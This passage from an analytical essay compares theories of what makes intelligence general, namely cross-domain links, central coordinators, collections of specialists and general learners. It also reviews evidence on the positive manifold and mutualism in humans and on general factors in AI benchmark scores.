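Connecting each capacity to a central coordinator takes far fewer links than connecting every pair of capacities. The capacities can also share a single check on whether an approach is working, and a body that can go to only one place at a time needs some way to choose between food and sleep. But a common format for exchanging information would save just as many links without a central controller, so efficiency is a good reason to expect a hub but a weaker reason to expect the hub to give orders. A hub is also a bottleneck, which may be part of why people struggle to do two demanding things at once.

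Another weakness of the heart comparison is that interdependence alone can't explain breadth, because narrow machines also have interdependent parts. A chess program, for example, stops working if someone deletes its rules for legal moves. Some parts of a mind also aren't essential in the way a heart is. Vision is Yudkowsky's main example of a sensory modality, but people blind from birth have general intelligence. He does allow that a different set of modalities could support it.

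Interdependence may explain why the most important parts of a mind don't show up in differences between people. In Yudkowsky's hypothetical example, an eye needs five independent genes, each found in 20% of the population, so only one person in 3,125 (0.2<sup>5</sup>) would have a complete eye. He concludes that evolution can build such a system only if nearly everyone has all the parts. If a mental coordinator is equally intricate, nearly everyone should have one, and test scores would mostly reflect minor variations.

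Specialised abilities may also develop after general ability, in which case the mind creates them as well as organising them. *The evolution of general intelligence*, a review of research on humans and other animals, points out that modular abilities can arise through learning and practice as well as through automatic development. The people who practised sums with ten letters until they were fast developed a very small ability of this kind.

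### The common format

A coordinator can combine the outputs of specialized capacities only if they are in a form it can process. For example, if navigation produces a map and social inference produces a judgment that a guest is confused, the coordinator needs both in such a form to use them together. Other capacities could then use the same form, which would create a link across domains. The hierarchical account would therefore depend on the cross-domain links it was meant to replace.

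The format could be very simple, however, since a coordinator might need only a number from each specialist estimating how well it will do. That is enough to choose a specialist but not to combine information from several of them. If the navigation system outputs only "seven out of ten", the language system still can't tell the guest to turn left at the church. Combining information requires a much richer format, which makes it hard to tell how much of the breadth comes from the coordination and how much from the format. Semmler's higher systems don't avoid this problem, because they learn to interpret the lower ones and so do the translating themselves.

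### Who directs the coordinator?

A coordinator that could choose the right capacity for any problem would seem to be generally intelligent already, so using it to explain the mind's generality leaves its own generality unexplained. Chiappe and MacDonald invite this objection when they write that mechanisms for solving novel problems are "by definition" unspecialised. A definition can't show that people have such a mechanism, since many specialised ones might solve new problems together. LessWrong's entry on *general intelligence* makes a related distinction between the great variety of human achievement, which needs to be explained, and theories of how it works.

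One answer is to build the coordinator from parts that aren't intelligent. Keeping a goal active, suppressing a habit and trying something else after a failure don't require much knowledge of the subject. Chiappe and MacDonald also explain where some of the goals come from. A hungry child doesn't have to work out what goal to pursue, because the goal is to stop being hungry, and the child has succeeded when the hunger goes away. Crying, searching and copying a sibling can all achieve this.

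The computer scientist Eric Baum went further in his 2006 exchange with Yudkowsky, arguing that the top level may need almost no knowledge of the problem. In Baum's Hayek system, modules bid for control, and an auctioneer with no knowledge of the problem picks the highest bid. Modules pay for control and keep what they earn, so those that bid too much go broke. Yudkowsky agreed that the top level can't be as clever as the whole system unless the rest does no thinking, but he saw no reason why it had to be simple. He also doubted that the brain has a single top. The limbic system, the prefrontal cortex and the cerebellum each seemed to him a centre of sorts.

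Baum's auctioneer ends the regress, but its choices are only as good as the bids. On an unfamiliar problem, the modules have no earnings to guide their bids, so they would have to bid according to how much the problem resembled earlier ones. If those came from another domain, recognising the resemblance would take the kind of link that the horizontal account describes.

### What would support the vertical account

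If the hierarchical account is right, a better coordinator should let a system handle a wider range of tasks even when its specialists and their shared format stay the same. Researchers could test this by building two such systems and giving only one a coordinator that sets intermediate goals, chooses among specialists and checks results. Both would need the same amount of computing and number of attempts, since extra attempts help almost any system. Removing the coordinator should do little harm to performance on familiar tasks that need one skill, and much more on tasks that are new or need several. Some people with frontal-lobe damage come close to this pattern when they understand a rule but fail to act on it.

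The coordinator also has to work in situations its designers didn't anticipate. If they have written a plan for every test, the intelligence is mostly theirs. A harder test would be to add an unfamiliar specialist, briefly describe what it does, and see whether the coordinator uses it sensibly on a new kind of problem. Even success would be hard to interpret if the coordinator were a large language model, because it would already have learned something about nearly every subject and might do just as well without specialists.

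## Two views that reject both accounts

Some researchers think that general intelligence needs neither links between domains nor a coordinator. Some of them think it comes from having enough specialised capacities (the specialist-collection view), and others think it comes from one broadly applicable way of learning (the general-learner view).

### An archipelago of experts

Krakauer and colleagues held that intelligence means doing more with less, so a huge collection of calculators wouldn't be intelligent. Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, replies that most human thinking wouldn't count as intelligent by that standard either. He cites research on surgeons, chess players and accountants, among others, to argue that experts mostly rely on a huge number of patterns, each tied to one kind of situation. They look flexible because they have seen so many variations that cases which seem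 new to an onlooker are familiar to them.

Kilov reasons that if human intelligence is like this, a machine built the same way should also count as intelligent. He imagines millions of separate modules with no shared format or unifying principle. One diagnoses retinal diseases, and others manage supply chains or read legal documents. He calls this an archipelago of experts and thinks current language models already resemble one.

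Kilov also explains why skill should become narrower as it improves. Magnus Carlsen could beat him at chess with any opening, but Carlsen has far fewer good choices against a player near his own level. Similarly, a pocketknife can get a cork out of a bottle, but a corkscrew does it much better and is useless for almost anything else.

Great scientists seem to be a counterexample, since some of them find one unifying idea after another. Kilov suggests that they may just be lucky. If 10,000 people each toss a coin 20 times, about 200 will get 15 or more heads by chance. (Kilov says about ten, but the higher number helps his case.) This shows only that luck could produce a run of discoveries. Kilov accepts that the inverse square law carried an idea across domains, but says such cases are uncommon. Even uncommon cases matter, though, because once somebody has found such a law, everyone else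 can learn it.

A bigger problem is that Kilov's evidence is about skills people already have. A surgeon's skill at one operation may be little help with another, but the surgeon can learn the second operation and then learn to sail. People could have only narrow skills and still be able to learn a very wide range of them. A fixed set of experts, however large, has no obvious way to deal with unfamiliar tasks.

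### Why evolution might favour specialists

Evolutionary psychologists reached a similar view by considering natural selection. *Evolutionary Psychology* (Cosmides and Tooby, 1993) sets out an approach that uses evolutionary biology to work out how the human mind is designed. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology*, the resulting theory denies that the mind is an all-purpose problem solver. A rule that works for choosing food would work badly for choosing a mate, so selection should favour a separate mechanism for each recurring problem. The anthropologist Donald Symons compared these mechanisms to organs, because the body has separate organs for pumping blood, digesting food and nourishing an embryo rather than one general-purpose organ.

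A completely general mind might also have trouble doing anything. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) lists several difficulties that Cosmides, Tooby and others have raised. An animal has to pick out the few things around it that matter, then choose among combinations of actions whose number grows exponentially. Some chances to learn come too rarely for trial and error to work. A mouse that had to discover for itself that hawks are dangerous might not survive its first encounter with one. A specialised mechanism avoids these problems by responding to a moving shape overhead and ignoring nearly everything else.

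This is a good argument for having specialists for ancient problems such as hawks. It doesn't answer Fodor's point about balancing a chequebook.

### Comparing uneven minds

A collection of specialists would probably be superhuman at some tasks and hopeless at others, and it may be impossible to say whether such a system is more intelligent than a person. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence. But there is no definitive list of either, and no definitive way to decide how much each goal or environment should count.

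Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that any single scale for ranking minds is arbitrary. Suppose system A scores 9 for reading and 3 for handling objects, while system B scores 5 and 6. If the two abilities count equally, A has the higher average, 6 to 5.5. If handling objects counts double, B has the higher average, about 5.7 to 5. They also argue that one bizarre mistake doesn't show that an AI system lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions don't show that people lack it.

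Some comparisons hold despite this argument. A system that can do everything another can, and more, is more general however the abilities are weighted. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves agree that a chess program is narrower than a person by almost any plausible measure.

Their argument helps the specialist-collection view, which no longer has to find a single ability behind all of a system's scores. But the argument is about what generality is, and the four views disagree about what produces it. A system with a coordinator or with many links across domains could have equally uneven abilities.

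### Tasks that no specialist covers

The main objection to the specialist-collection view is that something has to choose the right specialist, and something has to handle tasks that none of them covers. Digging wasps, for example, measure a hole before putting a larva and its food inside. Burkart and colleagues note that a wasp interrupted partway through has to start again from the beginning. It has no routine for handling interruptions. A larger collection of routines would have fewer gaps, but it would still have some.

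A modular account also can't easily leave out how modules are chosen. *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (Salatiello, 2026) describes a typical modular AI system as a set of modules, a routing function that decides which modules to use, and an aggregation function that combines their outputs. Kilov describes the modules but not what would choose between them or combine their outputs.

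Drexler (2019) offers the best reply in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He pictures advanced AI as a pool of services, such as translating languages or designing aircraft, rather than a single mind, and calls this "Comprehensive AI Services".

Drexler suggests that choosing a service could be fairly mechanical. A trained network would turn each task and each service into a vector, a long list of numbers. Training would make a task's vector point in nearly the same direction as the vectors of services that suit it. The system could compare vectors a and b by the cosine of the angle between them, a·b/(|a||b|), which is 1 when they point the same way and close to 0 for most unrelated pairs. A request to find rust in photographs of a bridge might score 0.9 against a service that finds cracks in concrete and 0.1 against one that translates Polish. Drexler cites a search method that Alibaba was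 already using to recommend products, which can find 100 close matches among more than ten million vectors in milliseconds.

If no service scores well, the system passes the task to services that build new services. These might adapt the crack-finder by training it on some pictures of rust. If that failed, broader and slower research services could try other designs, training methods and data. Drexler (2019) thinks this ability to build new services would make the whole pool general, and writes in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, "Automated service development is general intelligence."

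This answers the objection but gives up much of the specialist-collection view. The matching system does part of a coordinator's job, and Drexler expects high-level services to delegate work to narrower ones. The services that build other services are close to being a general learner. Drexler could reply that building a service also consists of narrow jobs, such as choosing a design and testing the result, each of which specialists can do. That reply works as long as the specialists' methods suit the new task. If they don't, something has to invent a better method, and the same objection then applies to the services that build other services.

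Matching has a similar weakness because it depends on the network placing an unfamiliar task near the right services. This is easy for rust and cracks, which look alike in photographs, but much harder for a lamp and a siren, whose resemblance is hidden.

### One learner for many tasks

In ancient Greece, captaining a ship, working as a smith and fighting with a spear all required the same two kinds of mental work, even though knowing about hulls doesn't help anyone forge a blade. One is carrying out long sequences of actions made up of shorter ones, such as the stages of entering a harbour or making a hinge. The other is correcting a movement while making it, such as when the ship is drifting off course or the hammer is landing off-centre. If a species' brain became better at these two kinds of work, the same change would make its members better at learning all three trades.

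The central argument for the general-learner view is that very different tasks contain many of the same subproblems, and human brains are better at solving them. This is a natural explanation for why humans are far better than chimpanzees at shipbuilding, metalwork, algebra and thousands of other things, since evolution can't have prepared them for each one separately. People may underestimate how much these tasks have in common because they can see ships and anvils more easily than the brain's work.

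On this view, people use the same ability to learn smithing and sailing. Knowledge doesn't have to pass from one domain to the other. The smith never uses facts about ships, and learning to sail might not make anyone a better smith. A higher-level process doesn't have to direct the two skills either.

It is less clear from the argument whether there is only one way of learning. Planning a sequence and correcting a movement are different jobs, and different parts of the brain may do them. If there are many shared subproblems, the general learner looks more like a collection of specialists, each useful for many tasks. Some tasks also have solutions specific to them. The program AlphaGo learned to beat the best human players at Go but couldn't do anything else.

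The computer scientist Richard Sutton reached a related conclusion from the history of AI in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Researchers kept building their own knowledge of a problem into their programs, which helped for a while, until more general methods overtook those programs by using more computing power. In chess, programs that searched enormous numbers of moves beat those that relied on human understanding. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems based on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Sutton concluded that researchers should concentrate on search and learning, the two methods that seem to keep improving as computing power grows.

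Language models fit Sutton's lesson well, since the same training gives them skills in many subjects. But most of his examples show researchers applying a general method to one problem at a time. The chess programs, for example, couldn't recognise speech. A method can therefore be general even if every system it produces is narrow, but the general-learner view requires a single system that learns many things.

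General training can also create specialists inside one system. Drexler describes a translation network that contained thousands of small "expert" networks and a component that selected several of them for each fragment of a sentence. The experts all had the same design and nobody assigned them roles, but during training they specialised in different aspects of grammar and meaning.

### Specialists that come from learning

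Burkart and colleagues think something similar happens in animals. They call modules that evolution supplies primary and modules that come from practice secondary. Young cats have a primary module that makes them respond to small moving objects with hunting movements. A student who has solved so many equations that the steps come automatically has a secondary one.

Both kinds of module are quick and take little effort, so an adult's speed and ease at a skill can't show that it is innate. How much the skill varies is a better sign. Chimpanzees from tool-using communities automatically see a stick as a possible tool, while genetically similar chimpanzees from other communities don't. This suggests that seeing sticks as possible tools is learned.

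A general learner could therefore produce a mind full of specialists, which weakens the case for the specialist-collection view. Burkart and colleagues also answer the worry that a completely general mind couldn't act. They say the learner can start with some biases. Human infants prefer to look at faces, and some animals learn to fear snakes more easily than flowers. Young animals can also copy adults, whose habits have at least kept them alive. These biases greatly reduce what the learner must consider without fixing what it will do.

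Burkart and colleagues argue that learning produces only some specialists, since humans and other vertebrates have a mix of primary and secondary modules. They base part of their case for general intelligence in animals on correlations between test scores. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, object that general intelligence in this sense is a statistical abstraction that explains little about how minds work or evolved. Even if they are right, practice can still create specialists, as the student's fluency with equations shows.

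### The No Free Lunch theorem

One mathematical result seems to rule out a general learner. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved that, averaged over all possible problems, no search method does better than any other. In their proof, a problem f gives a value to each of a finite set of options, and a method a tries m different options. The probability that the method finds a particular sequence of values d is P(d | f, m, a), and the sum of this probability over every possible f is the same for every method. A similar theorem covers learners that make predictions about cases they haven't seen.

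For example, suppose a light is either on or off each day, and a learner sees four days and has to predict the fifth. There are 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 possible five-day records, which form 16 pairs that match for the first four days and differ on the fifth. Any prediction is right for one record in each pair and wrong for the other. Every rule, including "same as yesterday" and "the opposite of yesterday", is therefore right for 16 of the 32 records.

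Salatiello argues from the theorem that if no one set of built-in assumptions suits every problem, designers should give up on a single all-purpose system and build modules with assumptions that suit particular problems. But a set of modules with a routing function is also a method, so the theorem applies to it too, and it would get 16 of the 32 lights right, the same as any other method.

The usual reply is that real problems are a small and unusually orderly subset of possible problems. If lights change at most once in five days, only ten of the 32 records are possible. "Same as yesterday" is right for eight of them and "the opposite of yesterday" for two. The theorem still holds across all 32 records, but nobody has to deal with all of them.

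A general learner is therefore possible if its assumptions fit the world. How well one learner does depends on how much structure real problems share. If sailing and metalwork have a lot in common, the same assumptions will work for both, but if every field has its own structure, separate modules may do better. Salatiello reports that modular networks can be very good at combining familiar skills in new ways when designers know how a task divides up and can match modules to its parts. In more realistic tests, where the division was unknown, the modules often didn't specialise and gave no consistent advantage.

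### What separates the two views

On either view, a finished mind could be full of specialists, but the views differ on how it gets new ones. Suppose some lights never change and others alternate every day. A collection of specialists could have one for each type and a rule for choosing between them. A learner that looks for the shortest repeating pattern would do just as well. Then a new kind of light appears, which is on for two days and off for one. Neither specialist fits the first four days, which are on, on, off, on, but the learner correctly predicts that the light will be on again on the fifth.

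The views also differ on what happens when part of a system improves. In a pure collection of modules, improving the chess module does nothing for the language module. If one compact method handles every domain, improving it should help in all of them at once. A third possibility is that a general method builds specialist modules, which then do the work. Improving that method would help the system learn its next language or game faster, but wouldn't necessarily improve the skills it already had.

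People seem closest to this third possibility. Some people with brain damage can't recognise faces but can still recognise other objects, and a few have the opposite problem, so the brain doesn't use one method for everything it sees. Yet face recognition also depends on experience. Six-month-old infants can tell monkey faces apart about as well as human faces, but by nine months they are much better with human ones. Evolution might have produced such a brain because no compact method works well in the real world, or because it had to modify existing brains. In the second case, engineers could learn little from the human brain about whether a compact method is possible.

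The four views differ as follows:

| View | What generality consists in | What happens with an unfamiliar task |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal account | Links that let one domain's knowledge or methods serve another | The system adapts something it knows from another domain |
| Vertical account | Higher-level processes that select, combine and direct specialised capacities | The system divides up the task and assigns the parts |
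| Specialist-collection view | Enough specialised capacities, with little linking them | The system uses the closest specialist, if one is close enough |
| General-learner view | One broadly applicable way of learning, which also produces the specialised capacities | The system learns a new capacity |

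## What correlations between abilities can and cannot show

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Someone with a large vocabulary, for example, is more likely than average to be good at picturing how a solid shape would look from behind. Spearman reported this pattern in 1904, and hundreds of studies have found it since. Psychologists call it the positive manifold, because the correlations between tests are all positive. Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation at about 0.45 to 0.50, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that one score predicts the other perfectly.

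Positive correlations between abilities could come from a single general ability, but several quite different kinds of mind would produce the same pattern, including one made of separate abilities that strengthen one another as they develop.

### g and the hierarchy of abilities

Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding a few underlying quantities, or factors, that could account for many correlations. When researchers apply it to mental tests, they get a general factor called g. A test's loading on g is its correlation with g. If two tests have nothing in common except g, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.8 and 0.5 give a correlation of 0.4.

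Spearman explained test scores with g and something specific to each test, but these weren't enough to explain why vocabulary correlates more strongly with reading comprehension than with mental rotation. In 1938 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a set of separate abilities, but these also correlated with one another. The usual model now has three levels. The bottom level consists of narrow skills, and the middle level consists of about 16 broad abilities, such as short-term memory and fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems). The top level is g, which accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance in test scores.

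A hierarchy with g at the top does not by itself support the vertical account, because it describes how abilities correlate, not whether one controls the others. Similarly, a country's average rainfall summarizes its regional averages without causing them. Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, point out that the same data usually also fit a model in which the broad abilities simply correlate and there is no g. They add that, mathematically, any set of tests with only positive correlations will yield a general factor. Finding g therefore adds no information beyond the positive correlations themselves, known as the positive manifold.

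g also describes differences between people, which makes it an odd thing to look for inside one person. Kovacs and Conway imagine the last survivor of a meteor strike. The survivor could still reason, remember and talk, but would no longer have g, because there would be nobody left to differ from.

### Common causes and shared parts

The oldest explanation for the positive manifold is a common cause. For example, if some people's neurons work faster or more efficiently, those people might do better on every test. A common cause fits the general-learner view, but it doesn't have to be a way of learning, or even a mental process. Arthur Jensen, one of the best-known defenders of g, said that g wasn't a mental process. Researchers have proposed processing speed, working memory and brain size, among other things, but none is generally accepted as the single cause.

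Brain damage can impair someone's spatial ability and spare their verbal ability, or the reverse. This is a problem for the idea that people use the same general ability on every test. It is compatible with a common cause like speed, since many separate mechanisms could all be fast.

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that test scores can correlate positively without a common cause. Suppose the mind has 370 small, unrelated processes that matter equally, and each of four tests uses 100 of them at random. Any two tests will then share about 27 processes (100 × 100/370), and their scores will have a correlation of about 0.27. All four tests correlate positively, although only about two of the 370 processes are used in all four.

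Thomson's theory has trouble explaining some findings. In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues list three objections from Jensen and Hans Eysenck. Some very narrow tests have high loadings on g, although they should use few processes. Repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards seem to use nearly all the same processes, yet they correlate only modestly. Damage to a shared pool of processes should impair many abilities slightly, but real brain damage sometimes impairs one ability badly.

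Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory is a less random version of Thomson's. Many tests need the same executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions, and each also needs processes specific to its content. A vocabulary test and a rotation test share only executive processes, while two vocabulary tests also share content-specific ones, which explains why similar tests form clusters. Kovacs simulated people with no single general ability, and their scores still fitted a model with g at the top. Kovacs and Conway (2019) conclude that IQ is an index of specific abilities, much as a cost-of-living index summarises prices without causing them.

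Of the three explanations, this theory is the closest to the vertical account, because its executive processes work much like a coordinator. The evidence for it is mixed. Troche (2021) tested whether overlapping executive processes produced the positive manifold and found no evidence that they did, though other executive processes might.

### How abilities could help one another grow

Van der Maas and colleagues proposed a third explanation, mutualism, by comparing the mind to a lake. Suppose ecologists measure the water quality, plants and fish in many lakes and find that lakes that do well on one measure tend to do well on all of them. The ecologists would probably think first of the ways in which clear water helps plants, plants help fish, and so on, rather than look for a single hidden quality that makes a lake good. Similarly, a better short-term memory helps a child develop better strategies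 for solving problems, and better strategies help the child make better use of a limited memory.

In their model, the level x<sub>i</sub> of each ability i grows according to

dx<sub>i</sub>/dt = a<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>(1 − x<sub>i</sub>/K<sub>i</sub>) + a<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>(Σ<sub>j</sub> M<sub>ij</sub>x<sub>j</sub>)/K<sub>i</sub>.

The first term describes growth that starts slowly, speeds up and levels off. K<sub>i</sub> is the level the ability would reach alone, given the person's biology, and a<sub>i</sub> is how fast it gets there. The second term adds the help it gets from every other ability j, and the coupling M<sub>ij</sub> is the strength of that help. Growth stops when the two terms add up to zero. Dividing by a<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub> and multiplying by K<sub>i</sub> then gives

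x<sub>i</sub> = K<sub>i</sub> + Σ<sub>j</sub> M<sub>ij</sub>x<sub>j</sub>.

Each ability ends up at its own limit plus what the other abilities add to it. Suppose someone has four abilities, each with a limit of K = 10, and every coupling is 0.1. Then the final level x of each ability satisfies x = 10 + 0.1 × 3x, so each reaches 10/0.7, or about 14.3, instead of 10.

Now suppose that people differ in their limits, and that a high limit for one ability says nothing about a person's limits for the others. Solving the four equations together gives

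x<sub>1</sub> = 1.039K<sub>1</sub> + 0.130(K<sub>2</sub> + K<sub>3</sub> + K<sub>4</sub>),

and the other three abilities follow the same pattern. If every K has a variance of 1, the correlations follow in a few steps:

1. The variance of each ability is 1.039² + 3 × 0.130² = 1.130.
2. The covariance of any two abilities is 2 × 1.039 × 0.130 + 2 × 0.130² = 0.304.
3. The correlation between them is 0.304/1.130, or about 0.27.
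4. The first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the four scores that captures the most variance, accounts for (1 + 3 × 0.27)/4, or about 45%.

The four limits were unrelated, but every pair of abilities now correlates positively. A single common factor with a loading of 0.52 for each ability would give the same correlations, because 0.52 × 0.52 is about 0.27. Thomson's 370 processes would also give them. We therefore can't distinguish these three models of the mind using one round of test scores, however many people take the tests.

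Weak couplings can produce strong correlations if there are enough abilities. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities and couplings of only 0.05, and the correlations were near 0.5, about the same as in real tests. They got similar results when about 5% of the couplings were negative, as might happen if practising chess took time away from learning French.

Couplings between abilities can also reproduce the hierarchy of factors. When the 16 simulated abilities were divided into four groups, with couplings of 0.08 within a group and 0.02 between groups, the scores had four correlated group factors and therefore a general factor above them. A single round of scores would be enough to detect some other patterns of coupling. For instance, if each ability helped only its neighbours in a circle, no standard factor model would be equivalent. But the patterns that produce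 the most human-like scores are the hardest to distinguish from g.

Under mutualism, people can have the same overall score for different reasons. One might have an exceptional memory that helped their other abilities develop, another an exceptional talent for language, and a third no outstanding strengths but no weaknesses. If mutualism is correct, searching for a single biological cause of g is a mistake.

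Mutualism is closest to the horizontal account, because it explains general intelligence through links between abilities. But these links, called couplings, don't have to carry knowledge from one domain to another. A child with a large vocabulary might impress a teacher, get into a harder class and become better at reasoning there. This would count as a coupling, although nothing the child knew about words was useful for reasoning.

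### Testing the same people again

The explanations make different predictions about growth. If mutualism is right, people who are good at one thing should later improve faster at another. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues, 2017) reports on 785 people aged 14 to 25 who took tests of vocabulary and reasoning about abstract patterns. About a year and a half later, 566 of them took the tests again.

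They compared three models. In one, a single g grew and raised both reasoning and vocabulary scores. In another, reasoning helped vocabulary but not the reverse, which fits the theory that people use their reasoning ability to acquire knowledge. In the mutualism model, each helped the other. The mutualism model fitted almost perfectly, and clearly better than the other two even after a penalty for its extra complexity. Among people with the same initial reasoning score, those with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning. The standardised effect was 0.20, which corresponds to about 4% of the variation in gains. The effect of reasoning on vocabulary gains was 0.14, or about 2%.

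In *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019) tested the first study's prediction that the effects would be stronger in younger children. They analysed scores from 227 children at about six, seven and eight years old. The effects of vocabulary on reasoning were 0.33 and 0.45 over the two intervals, and the effects of reasoning on vocabulary were 0.22 and 0.28. To check that their method wasn't biased towards mutualism, they simulated 1,000 datasets in which g was the cause. The method selected the g model in 999 of them.

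*Mutualistic coupling of vocabulary and non-verbal reasoning in children* reports effects of 0.13 to 0.28 between the ages of 7 and 13, in a group that included children with language disorders. It used a different reasoning test, in which children copy patterns with blocks.

Luck on the day of the test could produce results much like these, even though they look like good evidence for mutualism. Sorjonen, Ingre and colleagues (2023) use darts to explain the problem in *Dangers of including outcome at baseline as a covariate*. Suppose a professional usually scores 26 and a beginner usually scores 16, but both score 15 in one round. The professional's score will probably rise more in the next round because 15 was unusually low for a professional, even though neither player has become any better at darts.

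Similarly, if two people get the same reasoning score and one has a much larger vocabulary, that person is more likely to have scored below their usual level on the reasoning test. They will probably gain more next time, whether or not vocabulary helps reasoning. Average scores in the first study rose by less than one point on each test, so there was little real growth compared with this kind of chance variation.

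Sorjonen and colleagues reanalysed the 2017 data without comparing people who had the same initial score. The effect of vocabulary on gains in reasoning fell from 0.20 to −0.02. They also ran the original analysis backwards, using the later score as the starting point. A real effect should have changed sign, but the estimates stayed slightly positive and were not statistically significant.

This criticism is strong but doesn't refute mutualism. In the mutualism equation, an ability grows more slowly as it approaches its limit. People with large vocabularies also tend to start with better reasoning, so they have less room to improve, which can hide the help they get from vocabulary. Comparing people with the same initial reasoning score is a reasonable way to reveal that help, but it can also produce an apparent effect where none exists. The 2019 study corrected for some measurement error,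 but it based the correction on how consistent answers were within a test, which doesn't account for day-to-day variation in a child's performance.

A 2026 study by Ren and colleagues tested 160 Chinese schoolchildren three times and concluded that fluid reasoning and the ability to learn associations strengthen each other. In *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence*, Sorjonen, Melin and Melin (2026) simulated data with the same correlations and fitted five models. The type of model Ren and colleagues had used showed associative learning helping reasoning, but no significant effect of reasoning on associative learning. A model of changes in scores showed neither effect, and a model with no influence between the abilities also fitted the data very well.

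Long-term studies can therefore rule out some simple versions of g, but they haven't shown that one ability makes another grow. Training studies test this more directly by training one ability in randomly chosen people and checking whether another improves.

### The positive manifold in AI models

AI models that do well on one benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) also tend to do well on others. Ilić and Gignac collected scores on 12 tests from a public website in March 2024. The site listed 3,862 models, but many were near copies of one another, so the researchers kept only 591. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, much higher than in people, and a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance.

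More recent analyses have also found a strong general factor:

- Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, reviews earlier work of this kind and analyses scores from a public leaderboard. A standard factor analysis gave one factor that accounted for 72% of the variance the tests had in common.
- *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers 156 models and 10 widely used benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the total variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76.
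- *One Capability or Many?* (2026) covers 421 versions and settings of models. It adds a stricter check, which is whether the factors can predict scores on a benchmark that played no part in estimating them. For benchmarks of economically useful work, this check disagreed with the factor structure.

Researchers know some of the common causes of these correlations in AI models. Bigger models tend to do better at everything, and in Ilić and Gignac's data, the correlation between a model's size and its general factor score was about 0.6. Size could account for about 36% of the variance in that score (0.6²). Models also learn from much of the same text, and nearly all the tests require them to understand written instructions, so overlapping parts probably also contribute.

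Unconnected specialists could produce a positive manifold. Suppose several companies each sell a chess program, a translator and a medical adviser in one box. The programs in a box share no code and never exchange information. Richer companies can afford better programs, so a box with a good chess program will usually have a good translator too. Differences in the companies' budgets would therefore produce a large general factor across the boxes.

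### A general factor that weakened

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), David Krakauer, who with two colleagues defined intelligence as doing more with less, looked at how the pattern changed over time. He assembled scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, from February 2019 to December 2025, although 58% of the possible scores were missing. To compare periods, he used the 22 models that had scores on all four of these tests: general knowledge, school arithmetic problems, competition mathematics and short programming tasks.

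| Period | Models | Average correlation | Variance in first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that developers at first all made models larger and trained them on more text, which improved every ability together. Later they began to specialise. For example, some trained models to reason at length before answering, which helps more with competition mathematics than with recalling facts.

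The fall to 64% is the most striking result in the table but also the least reliable, because the last group has only four models. With four cases, the correlation between two unrelated, normally distributed scores is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. Krakauer's check shows that even with seven models, four unrelated tests would give a first component of 64% or more about one time in twenty. He couldn't run the check with four models, and he describes the result as provisional. The data also include no models released after 2025.

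The earlier fall has somewhat better support. On a set of five tests that added graduate-level science questions, the first component fell from 92% to 77% between the second and third periods. Each period had seven models, and the general factor was statistically significant in both. With so few models, though, one unusual model can change the result considerably.

Pooling all the periods hides the decline. Across the 19 models with scores on all five tests, the first component accounts for 90% of the variance, partly because later models are better at everything. A group of toddlers and adults would have a large general factor for the same reason. A strong general factor remained when Krakauer removed the effect of release date, though the figure dropped to 77%.

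He also reports signs of trade-offs beneath the general factor. After he subtracted it from the scores, seven of the ten correlations between tests were negative, and the average was −0.24. But the subtraction itself produces nearly all of this negative correlation. The five tests have almost equal weights in the general factor, so subtracting it is much like subtracting each model's average from its scores. Each model's remainders must then add up to about zero, so a high remainder on one test has to come with low remainders on others. With five tests, this gives an average correlation of about −0.25 even if there are no trade-offs between abilities.

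The pairs that stay positive are more informative. Competition mathematics correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic correlated with programming (0.53). The models therefore seem to differ in their strengths as well as in their overall level, but this doesn't show that improving one strength damages another.

### Is AI becoming less general?

In *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025, later revised), Subasioglu and Subasioglu argue from Krakauer's results that larger models have become more specialised instead of more general. They reason that if general intelligence comes from integrating specialised capacities, models whose capacities are becoming less integrated can't be moving towards it.

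A general factor can disappear even when models improve in every subject. Suppose three old models score 20, 40 and 60 in mathematics, and each gets the same score in writing. The correlation between the two subjects is 1. Three new models score 90, 85 and 80 in mathematics and 80, 85 and 90 in writing, so the correlation is −1 and the general factor is gone. Yet every new model is better at both subjects than every old one.

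Something like this happened in Krakauer's data between the second and third periods, when the average score on the five tests rose from 59% to 80% while the first component weakened. Rising scores can even cause correlations to fall, because when most models get nearly everything right on a test, the few remaining differences between them depend more on chance and on odd questions. Krakauer treats a benchmark as nearly useless for this purpose once the best models score above 90%.

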